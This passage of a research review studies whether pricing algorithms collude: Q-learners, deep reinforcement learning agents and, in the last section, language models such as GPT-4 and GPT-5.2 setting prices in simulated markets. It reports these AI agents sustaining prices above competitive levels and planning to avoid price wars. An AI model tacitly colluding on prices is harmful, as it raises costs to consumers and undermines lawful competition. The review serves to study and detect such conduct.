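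These gains can be converted to the same scale as the original loss. A program that could earn 17.5 percent more is earning about 85 percent of the maximum, so its total loss is 15 percent, or 0.74 percent per period. The longer-trained pairs lose 0.47 percent per period. Across all their learning settings, Calvano and colleagues found losses that were mostly below 0.5 percent and never above 1.2 percent, with less equilibrium play when the programs explored less. Both new figures fall within that range, so differences in training could explain much of the conflict between the results. But the longer-trained pairs still lose more than twice as much as the programs in the original main setting, and ten programs are too few to give a precise average. Both teams have published replication materials, so someone could settle the matter by applying the same calculation to both sets of programs.

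Den Boer and colleagues object that a small loss would not show collusion, because firms that always charge the low price can also be in equilibrium. This is true of the loss alone, but the objection matters less when prices are high. If a firm could earn more this period by undercutting, but keeping its price is still a best response, then undercutting must lower its later profits by at least as much as it gains now. So if a session has constant prices well above the Nash price and passes an exact best-response test, its firms are deterred from undercutting.

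*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) suggests that some programs deter even the best plan for undercutting them. Luo and colleagues calculated best responses to trained pricing policies and measured what both firms then earned. Some Q-learning policies continued to collude with a rival that played a best response, whereas policies from UCB, the bandit algorithm in the fourth section, were often easy to exploit. They found no evidence of credible threats between trained policies, but a frozen program's response can deter undercutting without being credible.

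### Price rises also trigger price wars

Lambin and Epivent found that price rises also set off price wars. To check this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program to charge the monopoly price for a period. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by pricing below its usual level, at about 1.51 on average instead of 1.78. Prices then recovered as they do after a cut.

*A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) describes starting a price war after a rival raises its price as punishing "invitations to collude". This is a strange way for a cartel to behave, because a firm that raises its price alone already loses customers, so its rival has no need to discourage it, and the price war costs both firms money.

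The theory nevertheless allows firms to punish a price rise. In the optimal punishments that Abreu studied, the response need not depend on how a firm departed from the agreed price. Punishing a price rise costs nothing in equilibrium because no firm has a reason to raise its price. Lambin and Epivent also accept that such punishment is consistent with equilibrium. The result therefore doesn't refute deterrence, but it makes a price war weaker evidence of a strategy aimed at undercutting. The programs may simply charge a low price in most unfamiliar states, as Lambin's account of learning inertia would predict.

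Lambin and Epivent also found that programs can settle on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and penalise departures from them. The folk theorem also permits such outcomes, provided each firm earns at least its minimax payoff. But the finding suggests that the price wars can keep a pair of programs at whatever prices they happened to settle on, even if both firms would be better off at other prices.

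### Scripted opponents and hand-built rules

A program that had learned how punishment works in general might recognise an unfamiliar opponent that punishes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested each trained program against an opponent that followed grim trigger and began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs undercut it and triggered permanent low prices. Four of the five programs tested from the longer-trained pairs did the same.

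The researchers had to choose the starting point carefully. From a random state, grim trigger may treat the initial price as a departure and charge the Nash price from the beginning. It then behaves exactly like an opponent that always charges the Nash price, so the test cannot show whether a program can distinguish the two.

Even with a cooperative start, a program can do badly on this test for reasons that have little to do with deterrence. A frozen program cannot learn about its new opponent. It can only look up last period's prices in a table it built with a different rival. If the opponent's cooperative price differs from the one the program trained with, the program may treat it as a departure and undercut the opponent in a price war, as a genuine punishment strategy might also do.

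The programs also did badly against a wider set of nine scripted opponents. Their average collusion index was 0.155, compared with about 0.67 against their training partners. The index ranged from 0.12 against an opponent that always charged the Nash price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. These results show that the programs did not learn a general method of cooperating, but their strategies could still deter the rivals they trained with.

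Another test compared each program's reactions with the single-period best response. A firm that cares only about current profit charges more when its rival charges more. The trained programs followed this pattern only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.18 and individual values from −0.70 to 0.84. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the programs' responses off the usual path do not follow best-response logic.

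Correlation with the one-period best response is the wrong standard for judging a punishment strategy. Grim trigger deters undercutting, yet its reactions would barely correlate with that response, because it reacts the same way to every price except the collusive one. Testing for subgame perfection is more relevant, and the programs of Calvano and colleagues almost always failed that test.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishment rules by hand to rule out that the table was too small to hold one. The first charged the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold. The second was grim trigger, which used the program's own last price to record that a punishment had begun. Both fit into a table with 225 states and 15 prices. When a scripted rival undercut them for five periods, the first rule punished it for exactly five periods and the second never stopped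 punishing it. The trained programs therefore had enough states for a punishment rule, so the limits on what they learned must come from the learning process.

### Why prices return after any disturbance

After a forced price cut, prices usually return to their previous level. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a simpler explanation based on how frozen policies work.

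Two frozen policies with one period of memory always respond to the same pair of prices in the same way. Since there are only 225 possible price pairs, one must eventually recur, and from then on prices stay constant or follow a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies (89 percent), every starting state led to the same constant prices or the same cycle. In these cases, prices must return to their usual pattern after any disturbance.

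To see how much of this is due to learning, the researchers repeated the test with tables of random numbers.

| | Trained pairs | Pairs of random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of resting points | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states leading to the main resting point | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Share of forced deviations followed by a return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods until the return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
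| Share of returns to a collusion index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Random tables contain no information about the market, but their prices still return to their earlier level in 70 percent of trials. A return alone is therefore poor evidence of a reward-punishment strategy. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, and more often leads to high prices.

Calvano and colleagues found that prices reached their long-run level from any starting state in 92 percent of their sessions. In 98 percent, at most two starting states failed to lead there. They took this as evidence that cooperation could recover even after both firms had departed from it. In a session they examined closely, both firms' prices first moved towards low levels and then climbed back, taking six periods on average and at most 18. They interpreted the low-price phase as the punishment.

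A strategy with a single resting point can still deter undercutting. In the two-price game, win-stay-lose-shift leads back to joint high prices from all four states, yet it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if firms are patient enough. Grim trigger has two resting points, one at high prices and one at low prices. The number of resting points partly reflects how forgiving a strategy is, but deterrence depends on how much profit the undercutting firm loses before prices recover.

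Calvano and colleagues also point to how far prices fall after a small cut. If one firm cuts its price from 1.78 to only 1.74, both firms charge about 1.54 or 1.55 in the next period, moving further from the usual price before they return to it. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if a stable system were simply returning to its rest point.

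The argument counts against a smooth system in which prices move steadily back towards 1.78. But a Q-table has separate entries for each state, so prices can differ greatly between neighbouring states. A pair of random tables could also jump from 1.74 to 1.54 and later return. The overshooting is compatible with punishment, but both it and the drop to 1.51 after a price rise could equally be left over from early training.

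### Unfamiliar rivals

Programs trained in a simulated market would meet unfamiliar rivals in a real one, so Calvano and colleagues rematched trained programs from different sessions. They switched exploration off but let the programs keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then rose again as the programs adapted. The programs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a profit gain somewhat below the original level. With exploration switched back on, they regained that level.

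Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) also switched learning off in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, to test what the trained policies could do without adapting. They used 20 prices and production costs from 1 to 1.7. The programs had profit gains of 70 to 87 percent when they played with their original partners. Profits dropped to the Nash level on average when the partners had been trained in the same market but from a different random start, and did not recover however long the programs played.

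| | Learning after rematching | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | On, without exploration | Profit gain 85% | About 20% at first, then a substantial recovery |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Off | Profit gain 70–87% | About 0 |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | On, without exploration | Profit gain 70–87% | Above 0 at first, then a substantial recovery |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Off | Collusion index 0.669 | 0.134 |

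The last row comes from 2,000 random matchings on the original 15-price grid. The average collusion index of 0.134 corresponds to a profit gain of about 22 percent if both firms charge the same price, close to the initial drop that Calvano and colleagues observed. The index varied widely across matchings, and prices were below the Nash level in 7.4 percent of them. Luo and colleagues also found that rematched Q-learners can earn less than the competitive profit if they do not adapt.

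Eschenbaum and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that each program learned rules that work only with its training partner. Two of their pairs settled on the same high price but responded quite differently to a forced price cut. They also took one program from a pair that could recover from any disturbance and matched it with a program from another pair. Prices could then settle at several levels, none of them the price both programs had charged before. When the new rival also had a different production cost, the profit gain fell by 72 percent on average.

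Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion is a convention between two particular programs, not a strategy that either would use with a different rival. The evidence for this is strong, but a convention can still depend on the threat of punishment. Repeated games have many equilibria, and punishment strategies that work in different equilibria may fail when paired. For example, if one firm expects a price of 1.78 and the other expects 1.85, each can mistake the other's normal price for a departure and punish it.

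To test this possibility, the researchers rematched programs that had previously settled on the same price. The collusion index was still only 0.138. But the programs may have used different sequences of low prices to mark the stages of a punishment, like the code with 1.43 and 1.47 in the second section. The result also depends on the starting state. Two programs that had both settled on a constant price of 1.78 would keep charging it forever if they started there. But the test averages over all 225 starting states, so it mostly measures whether the programs can return to the price they had settled on.

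The recovery after rematching does not show that the programs brought useful knowledge with them. The rematched programs did not explore, which alone could make them settle much faster than in the original training, when they could not settle until exploration had almost stopped. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso add that firms would have to relearn at real prices, over tens of thousands of periods in which they might lose money.

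Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program observe only its own last price, not its rival's. The programs then had to learn simpler patterns that depended less on the training partner, so high prices survived the change of partner in some markets. The researchers suggest that competition authorities should therefore watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms, even if each firm trains its own.

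These high prices cannot depend on a rival's punishment, because a frozen program whose only input is its own past price cannot respond to an undercut. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) attributes the stability of high prices in such a setting to "self-punishment", in which a program that departs from its usual price then follows a rule that lowers its own profit. Suppose a program usually charges 1.78, but its rule is to follow a price of 1.62 with one period at 1.97 and then return to 1.78. If a researcher forces it to cut its price to 1.62, it gains 0.031 in that period and loses 0.083 in the next, although its rival charges 1.78 throughout. The forced-deviation test would count the cut as unprofitable, but a firm free to choose its later prices could stay at 1.62 and earn about 10 percent more.

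## Larger state spaces: bigger tables and neural networks

A Q-learning program's state space grows with more firms in the market, more prices to choose from, or more periods in memory. This gives the program more to learn, but most of the simulations with larger tables did not increase training to match. Their results therefore reflect both the size of the table and a lack of training.

### How quickly a table outgrows its training

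With $n$ firms, $m$ prices and $k$ periods of memory, a Q-table has $m^{nk+1}$ entries. With 15 prices and one period of memory, the table has 3,375 entries for two firms, 50,625 for three and 759,375 for four. Adding a second period of memory in a two-firm market enlarges the table as much as adding two more firms. The program updates only one entry per period, regardless of the table's size.

Calvano and colleagues calculate how many times, on average, random exploration alone brings a program to each entry over a whole session:

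$$\nu=\frac{(m-1)^n}{m^{kn+n+1}\left[1-e^{-\beta(n+1)}\right]}$$

Here $\beta$ is the speed at which exploration fades. With one period of memory, a purely random visit requires $n+1$ random choices, because all $n$ firms must have picked last period's prices at random and the program must pick its current price at random. Adding a firm makes each combination of prices rarer and makes it less likely that all firms explore at the same time. The formula gives about 21 visits per entry in the standard market, 1 visit with three firms, and 0.05 with four. Random exploration therefore never reaches most of the four-firm table.

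The table shows how larger state spaces affected the results of Calvano and colleagues. They used the same exploration and learning settings in every row except the one with more exploration. The visits per entry follow from the formula.

| Market | Entries | Random visits per entry | Profit gain | Sessions at a Nash equilibrium | Forced cut unprofitable | Length of price war (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
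| Standard | 3,375 | 21 | 85% | 51% | 94% | 5.7 |
| Three firms | 50,625 | 1 | 64% | 18% | 88% | 11.7 |
| Three firms, more exploration | 50,625 | 17 | 75% | 31% | 91% | 7.5 |
| Four firms | 759,375 | 0.05 | 56% | 72% | 90% | 18.4 |
| 50 prices | 125,000 | 0.6 | 71% | 15% | 93% | 12.7 |
| 100 prices | 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 70% | 68% | 99% | 23.3 |
| Two periods of memory | 759,375 | 0.1 | 57% | 37% | 44% | 24.0 |

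Profits fell in all the larger state spaces, but forced price cuts usually remained unprofitable, except with the longer memory. In the three-firm market, Calvano and colleagues also let exploration fade about 17 times more slowly and lowered the learning rate from 0.15 to 0.05. The profit gain rose from 64 to 75 percent, and the punishments became harsher and shorter.

Lack of training therefore explains about half of the gap between two and three firms, and possibly more. At the lower learning rate, the starting value still makes up about 42 percent of an entry the program has reached only by chance, compared with 3 percent in the standard market. Part of the gap would probably remain even with perfect training, because theory predicts collusion is harder to sustain with more firms.

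### Price wars that nobody learned

The programs in markets with four firms or 100 prices explored each table entry the least, yet they were at a Nash equilibrium more often than the programs in the standard market. This may be because the starting values make a program in a two-firm market charge about 1.58 in any state it has learned nothing about.

With 100 prices, the profit gain of 70 percent corresponds to a price of about 1.70. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price by 7 percent on average, which would take it from 1.70 to 1.58. The programs may have fallen back on their starting values. If so, the resulting price war would still make undercutting unprofitable, but neither program would have learned to punish.

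The price of 1.70 may have the same origin. The two memoryless programs in the fourth section's example, which had learned only from a random rival, also settled at 1.70. Their profit gain was about 0.71, close to the 0.709 and 0.704 of the programs with 50 and 100 prices. The match could be a coincidence, and repeating the 100-price simulation with different starting values could help check that.

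The profit gain also depends on which prices are available, not just how many. When Calvano and colleagues kept 15 prices but spread them out so that the lowest was 0.99, the profit gain fell to 61 percent, although the table was no larger.

### Two million periods and up to 200 prices

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso varied the number of prices while keeping their range fixed. For each number of prices, they trained 1,024 pairs of programs for two million periods.

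| Number of prices | Entries | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 0.64 | 1.76 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.33 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 1.58 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.23 | 1.58 |

They had predicted this decline, arguing that a finer grid weakens coordination because it spreads the same amount of exploration over more states.

The results fit this explanation, but we can infer little from them about what large tables can eventually learn. The average price on the two finest grids is again 1.58, the best price against a rival that picks at random. Practically every pair of programs ended at that price, since the standard deviation of the collusion index fell from 0.13 with 15 prices to less than 0.003 with 100 or 200. With 200 prices, a program can update at most a quarter of its table entries in two million periods. These programs seem to have learned little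 beyond how to price against a random rival.

Calvano and colleagues' programs charged more with 100 prices, perhaps because they ran until their preferred prices stopped changing. If both firms charge 1.58, the profit gain is about 38 percent, compared with the 70 percent Calvano and colleagues found. Neither figure shows what programs would do after exploring such a large table thoroughly.

### Does a longer memory help?

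A program with two periods of memory can ignore the older prices and use any strategy available to a program with one, so it should be able to punish at least as well. Yet Calvano and colleagues found that with two periods of memory, the rival's price fell by only 3 percent after a forced cut, and most of the cuts were profitable. The programs must have failed to learn strategies that were available to them.

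More training would probably help. Calvano and colleagues report that more exploration restores some of the lost profit gain. Kasberger and colleagues also found that a second period of memory could raise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only when the programs explored much more.

With 15 prices, however, exploration would have to fade 225 times more slowly for a program with two periods of memory to make as many random visits per entry as in the standard market. Sessions in the standard market already take more than 1.5 million periods on average, so the longer sessions would take over 300 million, or more than 3,000 years if firms changed prices every five minutes.

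Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found that Q-learners charged less as their memory grew from one to three periods, although prices stayed above the Nash level. With three periods of memory, the table has about 171 million entries, and a program could update fewer than 1 percent of them in the million periods that each simulation lasted.

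Deng and colleagues then let each program remember only its own prices. A longer memory now raised prices instead of lowering them. These programs could not detect a rival's price cut, so they could not punish one. A larger table can therefore raise prices without making punishment possible.

### How a neural network learns about states it has not visited

Q-learning is slow partly because it treats neighbouring prices as unrelated. When a program learns how its rival responds to a price of 1.62, its estimates for 1.66 do not change. Calvano and colleagues call this inefficient because the table approximates a smooth function. They suggest that a program could learn faster by estimating the function directly, although its designer would then have to make somewhat arbitrary modelling choices.

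A neural network is one way to do this. It takes the state as its input and calculates values or prices from a set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Write $Q(s,a;w)$ for its estimate of the value of price $a$ in state $s$, where $w$ stands for all the weights. In the simplest version, the program adjusts the weights after each period:

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a';w)-Q(s,a;w)\right]\nabla_w Q(s,a;w)$$

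The term in square brackets is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, as in ordinary Q-learning. The last factor measures how strongly each weight affects the estimate. Most weights affect the estimates for many states and prices, so a single experience changes all of these estimates. Reinforcement learning with such networks is called deep reinforcement learning.

Generalising in this way could help programs learn to punish. If a firm loses money after cutting its price to 1.62, it can infer that a cut to 1.66 would also be unprofitable. However, grim trigger punishes a one-cent undercut as harshly as a thirty-cent one, and a network may not react strongly to a small undercut because it tends to respond similarly to similar prices.

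Suppose two firms in the standard market normally charge the same price, and one undercuts the other by one cent for a single period. The rival responds in the next period with a cut proportional to the first one, then returns to the usual price. The last column shows how large the response must be to make the undercut unprofitable at a discount factor of 0.95.

| Usual price | Gain from a one-cent undercut | Discounted loss for each cent of the rival's response | Response needed |
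|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 0.0010 | 0.0045 | 0.21 cents |
| 1.78 | 0.0034 | 0.0051 | 0.67 cents |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.0049 | 0.0047 | 1.05 cents |

To make a price cut unprofitable at the monopoly price, the rival has to lower its own price by more than the cut. If both firms followed such a rule, each would answer the other's cut with a larger one, and the price war would escalate. A smooth rule of this kind therefore works better at moderate prices. Tran and Yu estimate that a firm that cares only about current profit responds by lowering its price by 29 to 44 percent of the cut. At a price of 1.56, a weaker response than this is enough, so a forced cut can be unprofitable even if the rival has not learned to punish.

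### Deep Q-networks and PPO

Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace the Q-table with a neural network. They also use experience replay, which means they store past experiences and learn from random batches of them. Hettich applied DQN to the market studied by Calvano and colleagues in an early paper, *Algorithmic collusion: Insights from deep learning* (2021). Kevin Frick reports in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that Hettich's method converged faster than ordinary Q-learning, but still not within a commercially plausible time.

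Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts its pricing rule directly. It raises the probability of prices that did better than expected, but limits how far the rule can change in a single update.

Deng and colleagues compared both methods with Q-learning. In their main experiments, each program chose from 15 prices based on both firms' last prices. The two deep learning methods trained for 100,000 periods and Q-learning for a million, with 20 runs each. They used three markets, the first of which was the standard one. In the other two, customers buy from the cheaper firm, production is free, and total demand at price $p$ is $1-p$. In the third, each firm can also supply at most 0.6 units.

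| Approximate profit gain | Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard market | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

The deep learning programs priced much more competitively than the Q-learners, and even their higher profit gains may be largely due to the price grid. In the standard market, the grid alone can produce a profit gain of about 0.12. In the markets with identical products, the lowest price above zero is about 0.07, and the profit gain is 0.27 if both firms charge it. Both firms charging this price is also a one-period Nash equilibrium on that grid, because a firm could undercut its rival only by charging zero.

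Deng and colleagues do not report a forced-deviation test, but another of their experiments bears on punishment. Hiding the rival's prices from the deep learning programs made little difference to the outcome. If the programs had been using the rival's past prices to sustain collusion, hiding that information should have lowered prices noticeably.

They attribute the competitive prices partly to experience replay. Because a DQN program learns from experiences in random order, it is less likely to settle into a pattern of high prices with its rival. Experience replay cannot be the whole explanation, since Frick's programs also use it and their prices rise during training.

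How networks generalise may also contribute. Each update to a neural network changes its estimates for many prices, which makes it more like the synchronous programs of Asker and colleagues than a Q-table is. Those programs priced more competitively than ordinary Q-learners. But the network still has to estimate what other prices would have earned.

The length of training could matter too. Frick's programs first lowered their prices towards the Nash level and later raised them. Deng and colleagues stopped training when prices appeared stable, but a program's prices can be stable before it has finished learning.

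Results for PPO conflict. Deng and colleagues found prices near the Nash level in the standard market, while Frick reports profit gains above 80 percent after about 5,000 periods. The choice of algorithm alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether prices will be high. According to Frick, the PPO programs that earned these gains charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so the threat of punishment was not sustaining those prices.

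Deng and colleagues note that other recent studies of DQN and PPO focus on particular industries. One, by Friedrich and colleagues, covers markets with inventories and finite selling seasons. Punishment is harder to sustain there because a firm that undercuts at the end of a season can be punished only if its rivals remember the undercut when the next season begins.

### Continuous prices and a shorter training time

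Frick's study provides the most direct evidence on whether deep learning programs punish undercutting. It uses soft actor-critic, a version of actor-critic learning that Frick notes is not covered by Possnig's proofs. The actor is a neural network that takes both firms' last prices as input and outputs the average and spread of a probability distribution over prices. The program draws its price from this distribution, so it can charge any price within the allowed range.

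The program is trained to earn high profits while keeping its prices random enough to continue learning. It can experiment less in states where one price is clearly best and more in states where it has learned little. It compares each period's profit with a running estimate of average profit rather than discounting future profits, so there is no need to choose a discount factor for very short periods.

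Although the state contains only two prices, the actor has more than a million weights, about 300 times the number of entries in the standard Q-table. The program can train this many weights on 50,000 periods of data because it reuses each stored experience many times.

Frick trained 100 pairs of programs for 50,000 periods each, or about six years if firms changed prices every hour. The profit gain averaged about 30 percent and ranged from 10 to 60 percent across pairs. Two programs that picked prices at random from the same range would have a profit gain of 40 percent, because most of that range lies above the Nash price.

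Frick then ran a forced-deviation test with the randomness removed. The price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests, compared with 94 percent for the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues. This share did not increase as prices rose. It was 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, then fell to 29 percent before partly recovering.

Profitable cuts usually raised profit by only hundredths of a percent, but this does not show that punishment almost worked, because a one-period cut would gain little even without punishment. At the average profit gain, both firms would charge about 1.56. A firm that undercut to its one-period best response of about 1.51 would earn roughly 1 percent more in that period. If its rival never reacted, this gain would average only 0.01 percent over the 100 periods that Frick uses in one of the measures, but a firm that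 kept its price at 1.51 could earn the extra 1 percent in every period.

Whenever the cut was unprofitable, the rival lowered its price for one period and both firms then gradually returned to their earlier prices. But selecting cases where the undercutting firm lost money favours those where the rival cut its price. About 20 percent of the simulations with profitable cuts also showed some punishment, but it was too weak to deter the cut.

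Frick also tested longer and different deviations. When a firm repeated an unprofitable cut for five periods, the cut remained unprofitable 83 percent of the time. Deviating to other prices was on average no better for the undercutting firm than deviating to its one-period best response. These tests did not allow the firm to adapt its prices to its rival's response.

One pair that Frick examined had two resting points, one near the Nash price and one slightly above the monopoly price. After a small price cut from the higher point, prices gradually returned to it, but after a large cut they moved to the lower point and stayed there, as under grim trigger. Some of the other pairs had only one resting point.

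With three firms, the average profit gain was about 25 percent, and 30 percent of the sessions passed the forced-cut test. Both figures are only slightly lower than with two firms, although Frick did not change how the programs explored. With four firms, it took about 100,000 periods for punishments to make a sizeable share of cuts unprofitable. Adding firms thus seems to reduce performance less with neural networks than with Q-tables, but the networks start from a much lower profit level.

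### Deep learners against Q-learners

In another experiment, Deng and colleagues matched untrained deep learning programs with Q-learners that had already trained against each other for a million periods. The Q-learners kept their policies fixed while the deep learning programs trained for 100,000 periods.

In the standard market, the Q-learners kept charging about 1.75 to 1.80. The deep learning programs settled at about 1.60 and mostly had profit gains above 1, so they earned more than a firm does when both charge the monopoly price. The Q-learners' profit gains were close to zero, and their policies contained no punishment strong enough to deter this sustained undercutting.

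The deep learning programs came close to the average gain of 17.5 percent that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated for the best plan against a trained Q-learner. Raising the profit gain from 0.6, the Q-learners' average against each other, to 1 increases profit by about 16 percent. Trial and error can therefore find much of the available gain, at least while the Q-learner's policy is frozen.

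The experiment also supports Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov's argument that more sophisticated algorithms exploit seemingly collusive ones. If one firm adopts a better algorithm, it has a reason to undercut, and its rival then has a reason to replace or retrain its own program. Competition between different algorithms could therefore lower prices even if two copies of the older program would have kept them high.

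Better algorithms need not have this effect. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) studies a program that builds a model of each rival and learns to exploit its rivals' pricing behaviour. The paper argues that slightly more complex algorithms can overcome common objections to the viability of algorithmic collusion in real markets. In principle, a program that predicts its rivals' responses could recognise an effective punishment before experiencing it, but it could also recognise when a punishment is too weak to matter.

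Deng and colleagues trained DQN and PPO programs against each other in two arrangements. In one, the PPO program charged a price near the Nash level and earned almost the monopoly profit, while the DQN program moved towards the monopoly price and its profit fell to about the Nash level. In the other, the two programs charged similar prices on average. One firm's high price is therefore not enough to show that both firms are colluding.

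A simpler alternative to a neural network is a linear function, which multiplies features of the state by weights and adds up the results. Jeschonneck, in *Collusion among autonomous pricing algorithms utilizing function approximation methods*, combined linear functions with eligibility traces, which let a program use each new profit to revise its estimates for earlier choices as well. A program can then connect an undercut with the price war that follows without repeating the undercut. Jeschonneck found that such programs sustained supracompetitive prices, but that a rival could often profit in the short term by deviating.

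### What the deep learning studies tested

The two main studies applied few of the tests that researchers have used on Q-tables:

| | Frick | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Soft actor-critic | DQN and PPO |
| Past prices in the state | Both firms', one period | Both firms', one period |
| Available prices | Continuous range | 15 |
| Training | 50,000 periods | 100,000 periods |
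| Profit gain in the standard market | About 30% | About 10% and 0 |
| Forced price cut | Unprofitable in 36% of tests | Not reported |
| Forced price rise | Examined in one pair | Not reported |
| Trained deep learners with unfamiliar partners | Not tested | Not tested |
| Best plan against a frozen deep learner | Not calculated | Not calculated |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that researchers can also run the missing tests on deep learning programs, using forced price rises, scripted opponents and unfamiliar partners. Their argument that prices must eventually repeat does not apply to these programs, because it depends on a finite number of states.

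It is also practical to find the best plan against a frozen network when the state consists of only two prices. A researcher could approximate the best plan by dividing the price range into a fine grid, or train a new program against the frozen one, as Deng and colleagues did with Q-learners. This would show how much of the deterrence in Frick's successful cases remains when the undercutting firm can choose all its later prices.

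In these main experiments, the deep learning programs remembered only one period of past prices. Their state space was large only in the sense that they could distinguish more prices or generalise between them. The results therefore do not show whether a network that remembered many periods would learn to recognise departures and time its punishments better, or whether the extra information would only make learning harder, as it did for Q-tables.

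## Language models and market data, where the strategy must be inferred

A pricing program built on a large language model can use a much longer record of past prices than the networks in the previous section. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. To set prices, it reads a description of its task and a record of past periods, and replies with a price. If the record covers 100 periods and each of two firms has 100 possible prices, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible records, too many for any program to learn by trial and error what to charge after each one.

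A language model can respond to a price history it has never seen by using strategies learned in earlier training. Its weights normally stay fixed while it sets prices, and only its input text changes. A Q-learner has to discover punishment by trial and error, whereas a language model may already have been trained on text about price wars and cartels. Researchers cannot list what a language model would charge in every state, so they have to infer its strategy from its prices, its written plans or experiments.

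### GPT-4 in the standard market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both firms in the standard market. In each period, the model received its unit cost, the last 100 periods of both firms' prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote for itself in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not reveal the demand function or mention retaliation.

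Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 periods. In one version, they repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. In the other, they wrote that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both versions led to prices above the Nash price. Over the last 50 periods, the version that mentioned sales produced an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of about 55 percent. The version that stressed profit led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

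In February 2026 they repeated the runs that stressed profit with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43 percent. If both firms had steadily charged 1.79, the profit gain would have been nearly 90 percent, so prices must have differed widely between runs or between firms.

Adding a statement to GPT-4's instructions that earlier profit is preferable to later profit hardly changed prices. This is weak evidence against the idea that a threat of punishment supported those prices, because a firm with a mild preference for early profit may still be patient enough to collude.

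### What the notes and prices reveal

GPT-4's notes contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. A text classifier labeled 221 of these as being about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a new price. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Erasing the notes cannot explain both a rise and a fall, so the content of the plan matters. But the test covers only the concern about a price war in the model's plan, not whether the rival would have started one.

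They also estimated how each firm's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous period:

$$p_{i,t}=a_i+b\,p_{i,t-1}+c\,p_{j,t-1}$$

With the instructions that stressed profit, $b$ was 0.484 and $c$ was 0.103. With the other instructions, $b$ was 0.280 and $c$ was 0.022. Fish and colleagues consider these results consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, since a firm lowers its price after its rival does and then gradually returns to its old price.

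However, the estimated response is too small to deter undercutting. After a one-cent cut that lasts one period, the rival's price would fall by 0.103 cents, and the response would then roughly halve each period, for a total of about 0.2 cents. At a price of 1.78, the rival would have to lower its price by about 0.67 cents to make the cut unprofitable. The model may respond more strongly to large or deliberate cuts, but the regression cannot show this because it averages over ordinary price movements.

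A positive coefficient is not evidence of punishment, because a firm that maximises only its current profit would produce one too. Tran and Yu ran the same regression on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, after instructing it to ignore future profits. Its coefficient was 0.21, twice that of GPT-4. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* applies similar reward-punishment analyses to new experiments, and any regressions of this kind have the same limitation.

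### Forcing a language model to undercut

Fish and colleagues changed the model's notes but never forced it to cut its price, and the analyses in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) follow theirs. Tran and Yu forced price cuts and measured whether the cuts were profitable. They copied a running market, lowered one firm's price by 10 percent for one period in the copy, and let both versions continue with the same random draws wherever the software allowed. They took the difference between the two versions as the effect of the cut.

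The table shows how far the rival lowered its price for each cent of the cut, and how far a firm maximising current profit would have lowered it. The last column gives the change in the undercutting firm's profit as a multiple of one period's Nash profit.

| Model setting the prices | Rival's response | Response that maximises current profit | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.23 | 0.41 | −0.20 |
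| gpt-oss-120b | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| GPT-5.2, eight sessions | 1.01 | 0.37 | −0.49 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2, told to ignore the future | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| GPT-5.2, one session at a price of 1.81 | 0.99 | 0.43 | −0.28 |
| The same session, told to ignore the future | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.29 |

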